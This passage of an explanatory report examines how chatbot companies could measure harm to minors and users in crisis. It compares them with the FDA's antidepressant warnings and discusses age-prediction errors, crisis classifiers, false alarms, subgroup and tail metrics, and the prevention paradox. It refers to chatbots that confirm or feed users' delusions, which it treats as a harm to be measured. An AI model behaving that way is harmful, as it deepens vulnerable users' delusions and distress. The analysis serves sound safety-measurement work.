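The FDA's power to obtain data may be the hardest part of the precedent to replace for chatbots. Most of the adult antidepressant trials were unpublished, and published reports seldom mentioned suicidality. American law required companies to send the FDA reports of their trials, so its staff could check whether the submissions for the adult analysis were complete. No regulator receives reports of every chatbot company's experiments.

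A common definition is easier to achieve. The companies in the adult analysis searched their records for the same terms. Three raters who did not know which treatment a patient had received then sorted each event into one of seven categories, and a fourth led a discussion when they disagreed. Chatbot companies could agree on similar rules without giving up any data. At present, even OpenAI's two suicidality figures are based on different definitions.

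Chatbot companies have far more people to study than the FDA did. The FDA's pool of 77,200 patients was only just large enough to reveal an effect in people under 25, and ChatGPT has more than 15,000 times as many weekly users. If a company released a new model to a random half of its users first, it could compare signs of distress between the two halves by age. This would show how the new model's effects differ from the old one's, but not how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

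### Where the parallel breaks down

A chatbot can change within weeks, unlike an antidepressant, which stays chemically the same for decades. In OpenAI's difficult tests, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania more than three times as often as the August version. A ten-week trial that began in August would have ended after OpenAI had replaced the version being tested.

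Chatbots also seem to differ from one another more than antidepressants do. Stone and colleagues found little evidence that the risk varied between types of antidepressant, which gives some support to warning about the whole class. In DelusionEval, the test built from real users' chats, one current model endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as another. A single warning for all chatbots would treat these two models alike, and their average rate would be inaccurate for both.

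Patients in a drug trial have a diagnosis, and the placebo is a pill that looks the same as the drug. A chatbot user may want a recipe one time and comfort another. The right comparison for a chatbot is also unclear, since without it the user might talk to a friend, use a search engine or spend the time alone.

The boxed warning also relied on people other than the patient. The FDA addressed it to doctors, asked families to watch the child every day and had pharmacists hand out a guide with each prescription. Nobody prescribes a chatbot, and a lonely or deluded user would probably be alone when reading an on-screen warning. But unlike a tablet, which is the same for every patient, a chatbot can respond differently to different people, so a company need not warn every user if its chatbot can give safer replies to those at risk.

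### The cost to people who benefit

Stone and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the harm a warning can do if it deters the wrong people. For every 1,000 people who go without the drug, about five fewer become suicidal in the short term if they are under 25, and about 1.5 more do if they are 25 to 64. A warning that deterred 3.6 times as many people aged 25 to 64 as under-25s would therefore prevent no cases overall. Because there are far more people in the older group, this could happen even if the warning deterred a much smaller share of them.

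A warning can deter people it was not meant for, as the fall in use among older adults after 2004 suggests. It can also be misreported. Dawson and Pies note that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour. Regulators and their advisers have sometimes decided that a warning would do too much harm. Pink Sheet's *FDA Extends Antidepressant “Black Box” Warning On Suicidality To Young Adults* links to a report on advisers who accepted that epilepsy drugs carried a signal of suicidality but opposed a boxed warning because it might do more harm than good. Associated Press' *Top FDA drug official is trying to hire a friend* (2026) describes a petition for a boxed warning on antidepressants in pregnancy, and reports that outside experts consider its data flimsy and fear that pregnant women would stop treatment they need.

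The harm from restricting a product depends on how much the product helps the people who give it up. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* discusses how many children should benefit to justify one extra child harmed. If 4% of children become suicidal on the drug and 2% on placebo, the drug makes about one child in 50 suicidal. In 2004 fluoxetine was the only antidepressant the FDA had approved for depressed children, so the case for restricting the others was stronger. For chatbots, nobody knows the rate of harm or the size of the benefit. In the Danish psychiatric records, nearly as many patients apparently used chatbots constructively as were suspected of being harmed by them, and a ban on chatbots for psychiatric patients would have affected both groups.

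The FDA's warning reached the whole country at once, so researchers still can't agree on whether it prevented deaths or caused more of them. A chatbot company could avoid that problem by giving a new warning or time limit to randomly chosen users first. It could then count how many people in crisis got safer replies or contacted a crisis line, and how many others stopped using a chatbot that had helped them.

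## Identifying minors and people in crisis in order to measure harm

The FDA could compare under-25s with older patients because every antidepressant trial recorded each patient's age. A chatbot company often has only a birth date that the user typed in, and nobody tells it when a user enters a crisis. To calculate a harm rate for minors or people in crisis, the company has to decide which users belong to the group, including users who weren't harmed. Misclassifying users can hide a concentration of harm or create the appearance of one.

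### How companies estimate age

Companies have four main ways to find out whether a user is a minor. According to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, the industry uses the term "age assurance" for verifying age, estimating it from a face and inferring it from behaviour. Some companies also let parents link their accounts to their children's.

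| Method | Minors it misses | Adults it mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date entered by the user | Anyone who enters a false one | Few |
| Age predicted from behaviour | Those who use the chatbot as adults do, or share an adult's account | Those who use it as teenagers do |
| Selfie or identity document | Those who look 18, or whom nobody asks | Those who look young and have no document |
| Linked parent account | Those whose parents don't take part | Almost none |

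Character.AI's recent history shows that a stated birth date is weak evidence of age. After several lawsuits, the company announced that it would close open-ended chats to under-18s by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Software estimated users' ages from their account activity, and anyone it classified as a minor could submit a selfie and, if necessary, an identity document (PiunikaWeb, 2025). These checks applied only to American accounts at first (PiunikaWeb, 2025), but eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban for users in general. Outside the United States, the ban therefore seems to have relied at first on the birth dates users entered, and Hwb, a Welsh government education site, warns that users can easily enter a false one.

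Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors also affects what the company can measure. Any minor who still has these chats has been misclassified as an adult, so any harm to that minor counts towards the adult rate. The recorded rate of harm for minors in open-ended chats would be zero no matter how many minors still had them.

### Age predicted from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use and stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. When the model isn't confident about a user's age, OpenAI gives them the teen version.

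OpenAI does not seem to have published an error rate for its age-detection system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. It also reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The 12% figure is second-hand, and the system may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in teen mode, but nobody has published how many adults this affects.

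Suppose that ChatGPT has 100 million minors and 800 million adults, and that minors are five times as likely as adults to come to harm. If the system classifies 12% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors (an invented figure), the "minors" group will contain 88 million minors and 40 million adults. Its harm rate will be only about 3.5 times that of the "adults" group. Although each error rate sounds tolerable, together they would make the difference between minors and adults look much smaller than it is.

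The errors are also unlikely to be random. A teenager in crisis who talks to ChatGPT all night may be missed because a model that considers hours of use may see that pattern as less typical of a schoolchild. If the missed 12% were three times as likely to come to harm as the other minors, the rate among correctly identified minors would understate the rate among all minors by about a fifth. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a minor on a family computer may also inherit an adult profile, which may lead the model to classify them wrongly with high confidence.

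OpenAI's predictions can also change. If the company reclassified a million accounts in March, the measured rate of harm among minors might shift in April even if nobody's risk had changed. Researchers could avoid this by using each user's label from a set date and reporting separately on accounts whose labels later changed.

### Selfies and identity documents

Adults whom ChatGPT has placed in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside company that Character.AI also uses. Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once a user passes the check, OpenAI stops predicting their age. OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for these checks. Errors are presumably most common for people close to 18, because a photograph can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

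These checks correct only the mistake of placing adults in the teen version, because minors whom the system takes for adults have every reason not to verify their age. The number of adults who verify their way out is a minimum for how many adults OpenAI has mislabelled, but it can't be used to estimate how many minors the system has missed. The company could estimate that by asking a random sample of supposed adults to verify, but many minors would ignore the request, as would many adults who dislike handing over a photograph of their face.

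### Age revealed in conversation

Users often reveal their age in conversation, but companies don't always act on it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, run between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5 to 11, with misspellings, then asked each chatbot to estimate the user's age. When the messages stated an age or school grade, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages gave only hints, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the hints accumulated.

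None of the five chatbots blocked a child, although all five companies' policies barred under-13s. Google makes an exception for children whose parents consent through a supervised account. The researchers studied the chatbots' answers, not the companies' internal age systems, and they began testing before OpenAI started to roll out its own. But later in 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, found something similar. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to automatically place anyone in the teen version who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, but stating an age in the chat was apparently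 not enough.

Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. Any minors who use it have therefore given a false age, so comparing users by stated age can't separate them from adults.

### Linked parent accounts

A linked parent account is the most trustworthy evidence that a user is a minor, because an adult has confirmed it. But teenagers with linked accounts probably differ from other minors, since their parents know about the chatbot and set up the controls. Teenagers who use ChatGPT secretly, and those whose parents are absent or hostile, would be missing, so a harm rate based on linked accounts would probably be too low for minors as a whole.

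The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many families have linked accounts, or how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the link ends if ChatGPT identifies the account as belonging to someone aged 18 or over. If ChatGPT misidentified a teenager as an adult, the teenager would drop out of the measured group and the parent would lose the safety alerts.

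### Recognising a crisis

Researchers can run a crisis classifier on single messages or on a user's history. Using single messages is simpler and doesn't require storing much about anyone, but it misses people whose warning signs are spread across conversations. Using the history can connect those signs, but a long history contains more that could trigger a false alarm, and a user might keep the label after recovering.

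In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes on some of a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Those scores cover only the notes that exist, so they don't show how many people in crisis had no note or how many users had one by mistake. Researchers would need both numbers to estimate how many users are in crisis.

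ChatGPT's parental alerts may show a problem with using chat history to identify teenagers in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert followed. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If that holds generally, a count of alerts would miss teenagers who first use a chatbot during a crisis and would make long-standing users look more at risk than they are. OpenAI disputes the finding, saying in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active.

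Questionnaires can find people who never confide in a chatbot. A company could ask a random sample of users about recent suicidal thoughts, then check whether its classifier had flagged the users who reported them. But if 0.15% of users were at risk in a given week, a survey with 100,000 replies would find only about 150 of them, and people in acute psychosis would rarely reply.

Hospital and death records would show injuries, which classifiers and questionnaires don't measure well. The Danish researchers searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots but didn't have the patients' chat logs. Linking such records to chat logs would show whether people flagged by a classifier come to harm more often. However, records miss anyone who never sees a doctor, and most chatbot accounts hold no identifier that a hospital could match.

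### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians disagree fairly often, even though they seem the obvious judges of whether a user is in crisis. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the user was ill.

Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each clinician called a reply undesirable. Cohen's kappa, the measure introduced earlier for the donated chat logs, adjusts for agreement by chance:

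kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Whether 74% agreement is better than chance depends on how often the clinicians call a reply undesirable. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.48. If each called only 15% undesirable, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement would be no better than chance. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the true shares were probably closer to half. The company calls the agreement "fair".

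Clinicians in the Human Line Project survey often disagreed about whether a person had a suspected first mental illness (kappa 0.35), though they had short written accounts instead of conversations. Coders in the simulated "Lee" study reached a reliability of 0.86, but they graded replies rather than people's condition. Most of those replies came from a single long conversation, and the coders might agree less on thousands of different users.

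Simple percent agreement between clinicians would be useless for conversations drawn at random from all traffic. Two clinicians who each labelled 0.15% of users as at risk by chance would still agree on 99.7% of users, because both would label nearly everyone "not at risk".

### The rare-event problem

False alarms matter a lot when so few users are in danger. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 998,500 users whom it flags by mistake.

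| False-alarm rate | At-risk users flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Flagged share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 1,000 | 57% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 1.13% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the people who are not at risk, the share of users it flagged would be more than seven times the true share at risk. A reporter who applied it to 1.2 billion users would announce that 13.6 million were at risk when the real number was 1.8 million.

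Two epidemiologists, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, published a correction for this in 1978. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the test catches and false alarms among everyone else:

flagged share = catch rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the table's middle row, that is (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.15%, which recovers the starting figure.

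OpenAI has not said whether its own suicidality estimate, also 0.15% of weekly users, is the raw share of users flagged or has been corrected for classifier errors. If it is raw and the classifier catches 90% of cases, the true share would be 0.11% with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and under 0.06% with a rate of 0.1%. If it is raw and the classifier raises no false alarms but catches only half of cases, the true share would be 0.3%. In either case, the false-alarm rate could not be much above 0.15%, because false alarms alone would then outnumber all the flags. A raw estimate would therefore show that the classifier rarely flags people by mistake, but the number of users at risk would remain uncertain.

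### False trends and false concentration

A small change in the false-alarm rate can look like a trend in the number of people at risk. If the rate in the example rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, the flagged share would rise from 0.235% to 0.285%, an increase of about a fifth, even if no more people were at risk. A new version of the classifier could cause this, and so could a popular television drama about suicide that viewers discuss with a chatbot. A company can rule out the classifier by running the same version on old and new conversations. To rule out the drama, it would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

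False alarms can also make risk look more concentrated among heavy users than it is. If a classifier scores each message separately and wrongly flags 0.0044% of them, an average user who sends 22.5 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. Someone who sends 1,000 has a 4.3% chance. Even if both groups were equally likely to be at risk, heavy users would appear nearly 20 times as likely. The exaggeration would be smaller if most false alarms came from the same few people, such as crime novelists, regardless of how many messages they sent.

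False alarms can also distort comparisons between minors and adults. Teenagers may write, without meaning it, that homework makes them want to die. If the false-alarm rate were 0.3% for minors and 0.1% for adults, the flagged share could be nearly twice as high for minors even if the true risk were identical. Researchers therefore have to estimate error rates separately for each group before using the Rogan and Gladen formula to compare the groups.

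### Measuring the classifier's errors

Estimating the share of correct flags takes relatively little work. If clinicians read 500 randomly chosen flagged accounts and confirmed 57%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Finding the people the classifier missed is much harder. In the middle row of the table, the 150 missed people are among nearly a million unflagged users, or about one in 6,650, so clinicians would have to read some 330,000 accounts to find 50 of them.

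Human readers also face the rare-event problem. If they wrongly judged 0.1% of those 330,000 accounts to be at risk, they would add about 330 false cases to the 50 real ones. Companies can reduce the work by reading mostly accounts that the classifier nearly flagged, plus a small random sample of the rest. This would still miss people whose messages showed no signs of risk that the classifier could detect, so questionnaires would remain useful as a separate check.

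### Crisis as a passing state

Someone can be in crisis for two weeks and well for the rest of the year, which makes it hard to define the denominator of an injury rate. If 26,000 users each have one two-week crisis a year and 100 of them are injured during it, their crises add up to 1,000 years, so the rate is 10 injuries per 100 years spent in crisis. Dividing the same injuries by all 26,000 users over a full year gives 0.38 per 100 years, which is 26 times lower. Both rates are valid, but comparing one company's rate calculated the first way with another's calculated the second way would be misleading.

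People also tend to be flagged as in crisis when they are at their worst, and many then improve whatever the chatbot does. If 70% of flagged users showed no signs of crisis a month later, a company might credit its new safeguard. To know whether the safeguard helped, the company would need to compare these users with similar users who didn't have it, for example by first introducing it for a random half of users.

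Researchers must also decide who was in crisis without knowing who was later injured. Otherwise, they may read the chats of someone who died more closely than other users' chats and find signs they would have missed in a living user. Almost every injured person would then count as having been in crisis, and the measured rate of injury among people in crisis would be too high.

### When the chatbot causes the crisis

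Comparing injury rates only among users in crisis can hide the harm a chatbot does by pushing people into crisis. Suppose two chatbots each have a million similar users. With chatbot A, 1,000 users enter a crisis and ten of them are injured. Chatbot B feeds delusions, which pushes another 1,000 people into crisis. If those people are injured at the same rate, B has 2,000 users in crisis and 20 injuries. The injury rate among users in crisis is 1% for both chatbots, even though twice as many of B's users are injured.

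B can even look safer. If only five of its additional 1,000 people are injured, the rate among its users in crisis is 15 in 2,000, or 0.75%. Statisticians call this error post-treatment bias, because the researchers have sorted people by something the treatment can change.

Sorting people by their state before they start using the chatbot avoids this. A short questionnaire at sign-up could record earlier diagnoses and current symptoms, and researchers could then follow everyone in each group, including those who fell into crisis later. For existing users, a company could record their state just before it released a new model, which would allow a comparison with the old model but not with using no chatbot. This approach would classify someone like Mathias Habib, whose family says he was healthy when he began using ChatGPT, as low-risk at the start, so a death like his would count as evidence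 that low-risk users can come to harm.

Age has the same advantage because a chatbot can't change it, though a chatbot can affect the age that a company predicts. If a chatbot led an adult to stay up late and talk mostly about loneliness, a model that predicts age from hours and topics might classify the account as a teenager's. A stated or verified age is therefore safer for this purpose, despite its other faults.

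### What measurement costs in privacy

Measuring harm to minors and people in crisis means collecting the information people most want to keep private, often without their knowledge. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company would label 11,335 of every million users as at risk, nearly 10,000 of them wrongly. Some users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that someone might be alerted, which would lower the measured rate of crisis.

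US law gives companies a reason not to identify young children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service that knowingly collects personal information from under-13s to get a parent's consent first, and most of the audited chatbots' policies ban such children outright. A company that identified them in order to study harm would have to delete their data or seek consent. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* accuses the chatbots of wilful ignorance, because some denied that the user was a child while answering in childish language. That seems too strong a claim about the companies' intentions, since a language model may simply match the user's style. But the legal incentive remains, and as a result nobody knows how often young children come to harm.

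Banning a group of users also removes them from the data used to measure harm. Character.AI's ban may well protect many teenagers, but no one can use the company's data to find out what happens to those who moved to another chatbot.

### Designs that reduce the privacy cost

In a consenting panel, users agree to answer questionnaires from the start, let researchers classify their chats and perhaps share their medical records. This is the most respectful design and gives the richest data, but people who distrust companies or are hiding something will refuse. Minors would normally need a parent's permission, which would exclude many of the teenagers who talk to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents. A panel would also have to be large, because at a rate of 0.15%, only about 300 of 200,000 members would be at risk in any given week. Recruiting more members through psychiatric clinics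 would help, as long as researchers analysed their data separately.

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive information so that the chatbot company never sees it. Persona already does roughly this for age. It deletes the selfie or document within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes a further step, in which users verify their age on their own device and share only a token showing, for example, that they are over 18. The token would be enough to calculate harm rates by age group, though a child could still borrow a parent's phone and be counted as an adult.

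Aggregate linkage applies the same idea to injuries. A company would send coded identities and group labels to a health agency or university, which would match them to hospital and death records and return only totals, such as the number of minors admitted after a suicide attempt. This would keep individual admissions hidden from the company and chats hidden from the hospital. The method requires reliable identities, so the sample would again skew toward people willing to verify theirs. Agencies also commonly withhold very small totals or add random noise to protect privacy. Noise of about ten would barely affect a total of 1,500 but could make a total of 15 useless, and rare injuries in a small group of users would produce many totals that small.

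None of these designs would help a particular person in danger, because researchers who can't identify users can't warn anyone. A company could run its safety alerts separately and keep the alert data out of the study. But researchers who recognise a crisis in a panel member's chats would need a plan for responding. If they intervene, as most ethics committees would probably expect, they change the outcome they set out to measure.

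## Percentile metrics, subgroup metrics and the average

After defining groups such as minors and users in crisis, a company still has to choose whether to publish an average over all users, a figure for the worst-affected few, or a rate for each group. For harms that a person either suffers or doesn't, such as a hospital admission, a figure for the worst-affected 1% usually adds no information beyond the average, so subgroup rates are more useful. Figures for the worst-affected users work better for things that vary by degree, such as hours of use.

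### Six ways to summarise the same data

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and researchers count how many of its replies to each user in one month confirmed a delusional claim. They find that 950 users received none, 40 received one each, nine received ten each, and one received 270, for a total of 400. A hundred of the users are minors, and together they received 80 of these replies. In the table, x is the number of such replies a user received and n is the number of users.

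| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of x over all users ÷ n | 0.4 |
| Share borne by the top 1% | sum of x over the top 1% ÷ sum of x over all users | 90% |
| Value at the 99th percentile | smallest value that at least 99% of users do not exceed | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | sum of x over the top 1% ÷ (0.01 × n) | 36 |
| Rate per subgroup | sum of x over the group ÷ number of users in the group | 0.8 for minors, 0.36 for adults |
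| Worst-subgroup rate | largest of the subgroup rates | 0.8 |

The top 1% share comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe income inequality. The curve ranks users from least to most affected and plots L(p), the share of the total that falls on the lowest-ranked fraction p of users. Here L(0.95) is zero and L(0.99) is 10%, so the top 1% bears 1 − L(0.99), or 90%. If every user had received the same number of replies, the curve would be the straight line L(p) = p.

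The mean of the worst 1% is borrowed from finance, where it is called expected shortfall and describes the average loss on a bank's worst days. It is tied to the average and the top share:

mean of the worst 1% = average × share borne by the top 1% ÷ 0.01

In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 36. If a company publishes two of these three numbers, readers can therefore calculate the third.

The value at the 99th percentile is much less informative, because it doesn't reflect how badly the people above it fare. If the most affected user had received 2,700 replies instead of 270, the 99th percentile would still be 1, while the mean of the worst 1% would jump from 36 to 279. But a labelling error on that one account could produce the same jump. With so few users, neither figure is very useful by itself.

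The subgroup rates look mild by comparison. Minors received twice as many of these replies per person as adults did, but they averaged only 0.8 a month because most received none. The rates don't show that ten people received nine-tenths of the replies.

### Why percentiles fail for yes-or-no harms

Suppose that 0.07% of users suffer a harm that a person either has or doesn't have. (OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, though those are signs of distress and not injuries.) If each harmed user scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the median, the 99th percentile and the 99.9th percentile are all 0. Every percentile above 99.93 is 1, whatever the chatbot did.

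The worst 1% of users includes everyone who was harmed, and the rest of that group is unharmed, so its mean is 0.07 ÷ 1, or 7%. This is the average multiplied by 100, so if the harm rate doubles or halves, both numbers do too. A company that reported "7% of our worst-affected users" would be giving the same information as its average in a more alarming form.

The top 1% share can suggest extreme concentration even when harm strikes at random. It is 100% in this example, as it would be for any yes-or-no harm that affects fewer than 1% of users. If every user had the same 0.07% risk, the harmed users would still all be in the top 1%, because researchers ranked people by whether they had been harmed.

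To find out whether risk is concentrated, researchers have to rank users by something known before the harm occurred, such as hours of use in the previous month. Suppose that 700 of a million users are harmed, and 140 of them were among the heaviest 1% of users the month before. If risk were equal, that group would have had seven cases. Instead it accounts for 20% of the harmed users. Its rate of harm is 1.4%, about 25 times the rate of about 0.057% for everyone else. The 1.4% is a subgroup rate, with "heaviest 1%" as the subgroup.

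### Measuring the tail of exposure

Percentile metrics do add information to the average for measures that vary by degree, such as hours of use per day, nights with more than four hours of use, and confirmations of a delusional claim. Another example is the per-user score in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which is the share of a person's conversations that triggered a label. Two chatbots could each average 0.4 confirmations per user, one by giving 40% of its users a single confirmation and the other by giving a few people hundreds. The second seems far more likely to produce a delusional spiral, and the mean for the 1% of users with the most confirmations would be up to 40, compared with 1 for the first.

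Misinformation researchers have made the best-developed case for measuring this way. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, published in *Science* in 2019, Nir Grinberg and four colleagues linked about 16,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records and estimated which posts each person would have seen. They found that 1% of the people accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% for nearly 80% of the fake news shared. An average would have been a poor guide both to the typical user, who had almost no exposure, and to the small group with a great deal.

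In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Ceren Budak and four colleagues argued that the average person sees little false and inflammatory content, less than public debate suggests, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe of people strongly motivated to seek it out. They recommended holding platforms accountable for exposure in the tails of the distribution, where consumption is highest and the danger of real-world harm greatest. They also wanted companies to give outside researchers more data, since outsiders usually can't measure exposure in the tail.

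The same reasoning fits chatbots fairly well, because a company can count flattering or delusion-confirming replies far more easily than injuries. But the misinformation studies measured exposure, and concentrated exposure does not guarantee concentrated harm. Someone who reads 500 false stories may have already believed them all and be unaffected, while a single story might change an occasional reader's mind. Chatbot harm might instead be concentrated among heavy users, if it comes from months of repetition. A tail metric is a good measure of danger only if danger rises at least as fast as the number of harmful replies a user receives, and nobody has established this for chatbots.

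Sample size also matters. In a panel of 16,000 people, the top 0.1% is about 16 people. Grinberg and colleagues could say that sharing was extremely concentrated, but we could learn little about prolific sharers in general from a description of those 16. Chatbot companies have enough users to avoid this problem, but most outside researchers do not.

Tail figures can also fall when more people join a chatbot, even if nobody becomes safer. If another 1,000 people joined the chatbot in the first example and received no harmful replies, the worst 1% would grow from ten people to 20, and their mean would fall from 36 to 18.5. Counting the users above a fixed threshold avoids this, since ten users would have received ten or more harmful replies with or without the newcomers.

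### Where subgroup rates fail

Subgroup rates can reveal differences that an average hides, as they did for age in the antidepressant trials, but they have limitations. Companies often lack the labels needed to sort users, and sorting errors can make a real difference between groups look smaller. Even with perfect labels, a small group may have too few cases to support any conclusion. If three of 50,000 minors are injured in a year, the rate is 6 per 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18. If six are injured the next year, the rate doubles, with an interval from about 4 to 26. A newspaper could then report that injuries among children had doubled when the increase was due to chance.

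Trying many groups makes this worse. Suppose a company divides 200,000 users into 20 groups of 10,000, and everyone has the same risk, 1 in 10,000. Each group would have one case on average, but the chance that at least one group has three or more is about 81%, so the worst-subgroup rate will usually be at least three times the true risk. That rate also tends to rise with the number of groups, so a company that checks more groups will tend to look more dangerous than one that checks fewer.

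There are two standard remedies. Researchers can name the groups before seeing any results, as the FDA's scientists did with the under-25s. They can also pull the rates of small groups towards the average, as if each group contained some additional users with an average risk:

adjusted rate = (cases + average rate × m) ÷ (users + m)

Here m is the number of imaginary users, which statisticians estimate from how much the groups' true rates seem to differ. With m at 20,000, a group with three cases among 10,000 users has an adjusted rate of 5 ÷ 30,000, or about 1.7 in 10,000, instead of 3 in 10,000. The rate for a group of a million users would hardly change. The adjustment also makes a small group with a high risk look safer than it is, so the company should publish the raw counts as well.

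Risk may also depend on a combination of traits. Suppose that a tenth of a million users are minors, a tenth regularly use the chatbot overnight, and 10,000 people do both. Those 10,000 have a risk of 200 per 100,000, and everyone else has a risk of 5 per 100,000. The rate is then 24.5 per 100,000 for minors and the same for overnight users. Nine-tenths of each group are at no higher risk than other users, but the two rates alone suggest that all minors and all overnight users are at moderately higher risk. Reporting the overlap separately would reveal the difference, but every additional trait doubles the number of groups and shrinks the counts.

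A group's average can hide a tail, just as an overall average can. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT voice users and received 1,743 replies from heavy users and 2,333 from randomly chosen ones. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority in each regarded ChatGPT as a friend. But a small share of the heavy users had emotional conversations far more often than the rest, so the "heavy users" category was too broad to pick out the people OpenAI was interested in.

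A company can also make its product look safer by changing how it defines a group. If 40 of 10,000 users in crisis are injured, the rate is 0.4%. If the company then widens the definition to include 90,000 people who had only complained of stress, ten of whom were injured, the rate falls to 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%, and the product appears eight times safer. An outside body could prevent this by setting the definitions, requiring companies to publish the size of each group, and making them recalculate old figures whenever a definition changes.

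### The prevention paradox

The most serious objection to concentrating on high-risk users comes from the work of Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist who studied heart disease. In the 1980s he pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. For example, most heart attacks don't happen to the people with the highest cholesterol, because there are so few of them. One consequence, which he called the prevention paradox, is that a measure that prevents many deaths across a population offers little to each participant.

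Suppose that 1% of a million chatbot users have a yearly injury risk of 100 per 100,000, and the other 99% have a risk of 5 per 100,000. Members of the high-risk group are 20 times as likely to be injured, but the 10,000 of them have ten injuries a year, while the other 990,000 users have 49.5. About 83% of the injuries therefore occur outside the high-risk group. Perfect protection for that group would prevent ten injuries a year, fewer than the nearly 12 prevented by a design change that cut everyone's risk by a fifth.

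The result depends on how much higher the risk is. If the high-risk group makes up a fraction q of the users and its members are k times as likely as others to be injured, then:

group's share of injuries = qk ÷ (qk + 1 − q)

With q at 1%, the group accounts for 17% of injuries when k is 20, half when k is 99, and 91% when k is 1,000. So a vulnerable 1% of users would bear most of the harm only if their risk were at least about a hundred times that of other users. No published study of chatbots measures k for injuries, so no one knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

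Making a chatbot less inclined to confirm strange beliefs has almost no downside for most users, and it protects high-risk people without the company having to identify them. Someone who wants to protect vulnerable users might still object that a universal measure annoys a billion people to help a few. That is a good argument against limiting everyone to an hour a day, but it's weaker against a change in the model itself.

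Subgroup rates are still useful despite the paradox, but a company should publish alongside them the share of injuries that occur outside its named groups. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a safety programme that worked perfectly for minors and users in crisis would still leave most injuries unaddressed.

### Counting benefits as well

High-risk users may also benefit most from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten injuries a year among 10,000 users in crisis and prevents 25, for instance by persuading people to call a friend. The harm rate of 100 per 100,000 would make this the group most in need of protection from the chatbot, but banning its members would lead to 15 more injuries a year.

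Prevented injuries leave no record, so a company would need a randomised comparison to estimate the net effect of harm and benefit. The evidence on benefits is thin. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, reviewed it in *AI Chatbots* (2026). Some studies found less loneliness, depression or anxiety among chatbot users, but they were small and lasted days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

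The commission also observes that the same qualities, such as constant availability and an unfailingly supportive tone, can help one person and harm another. A harm rate is therefore hard to act on without a benefit rate. If constant availability caused 5 injuries and prevented 20, shutting the chatbot off at night would be a mistake, even if all 5 injuries had happened at night.

### What laws ask companies to publish

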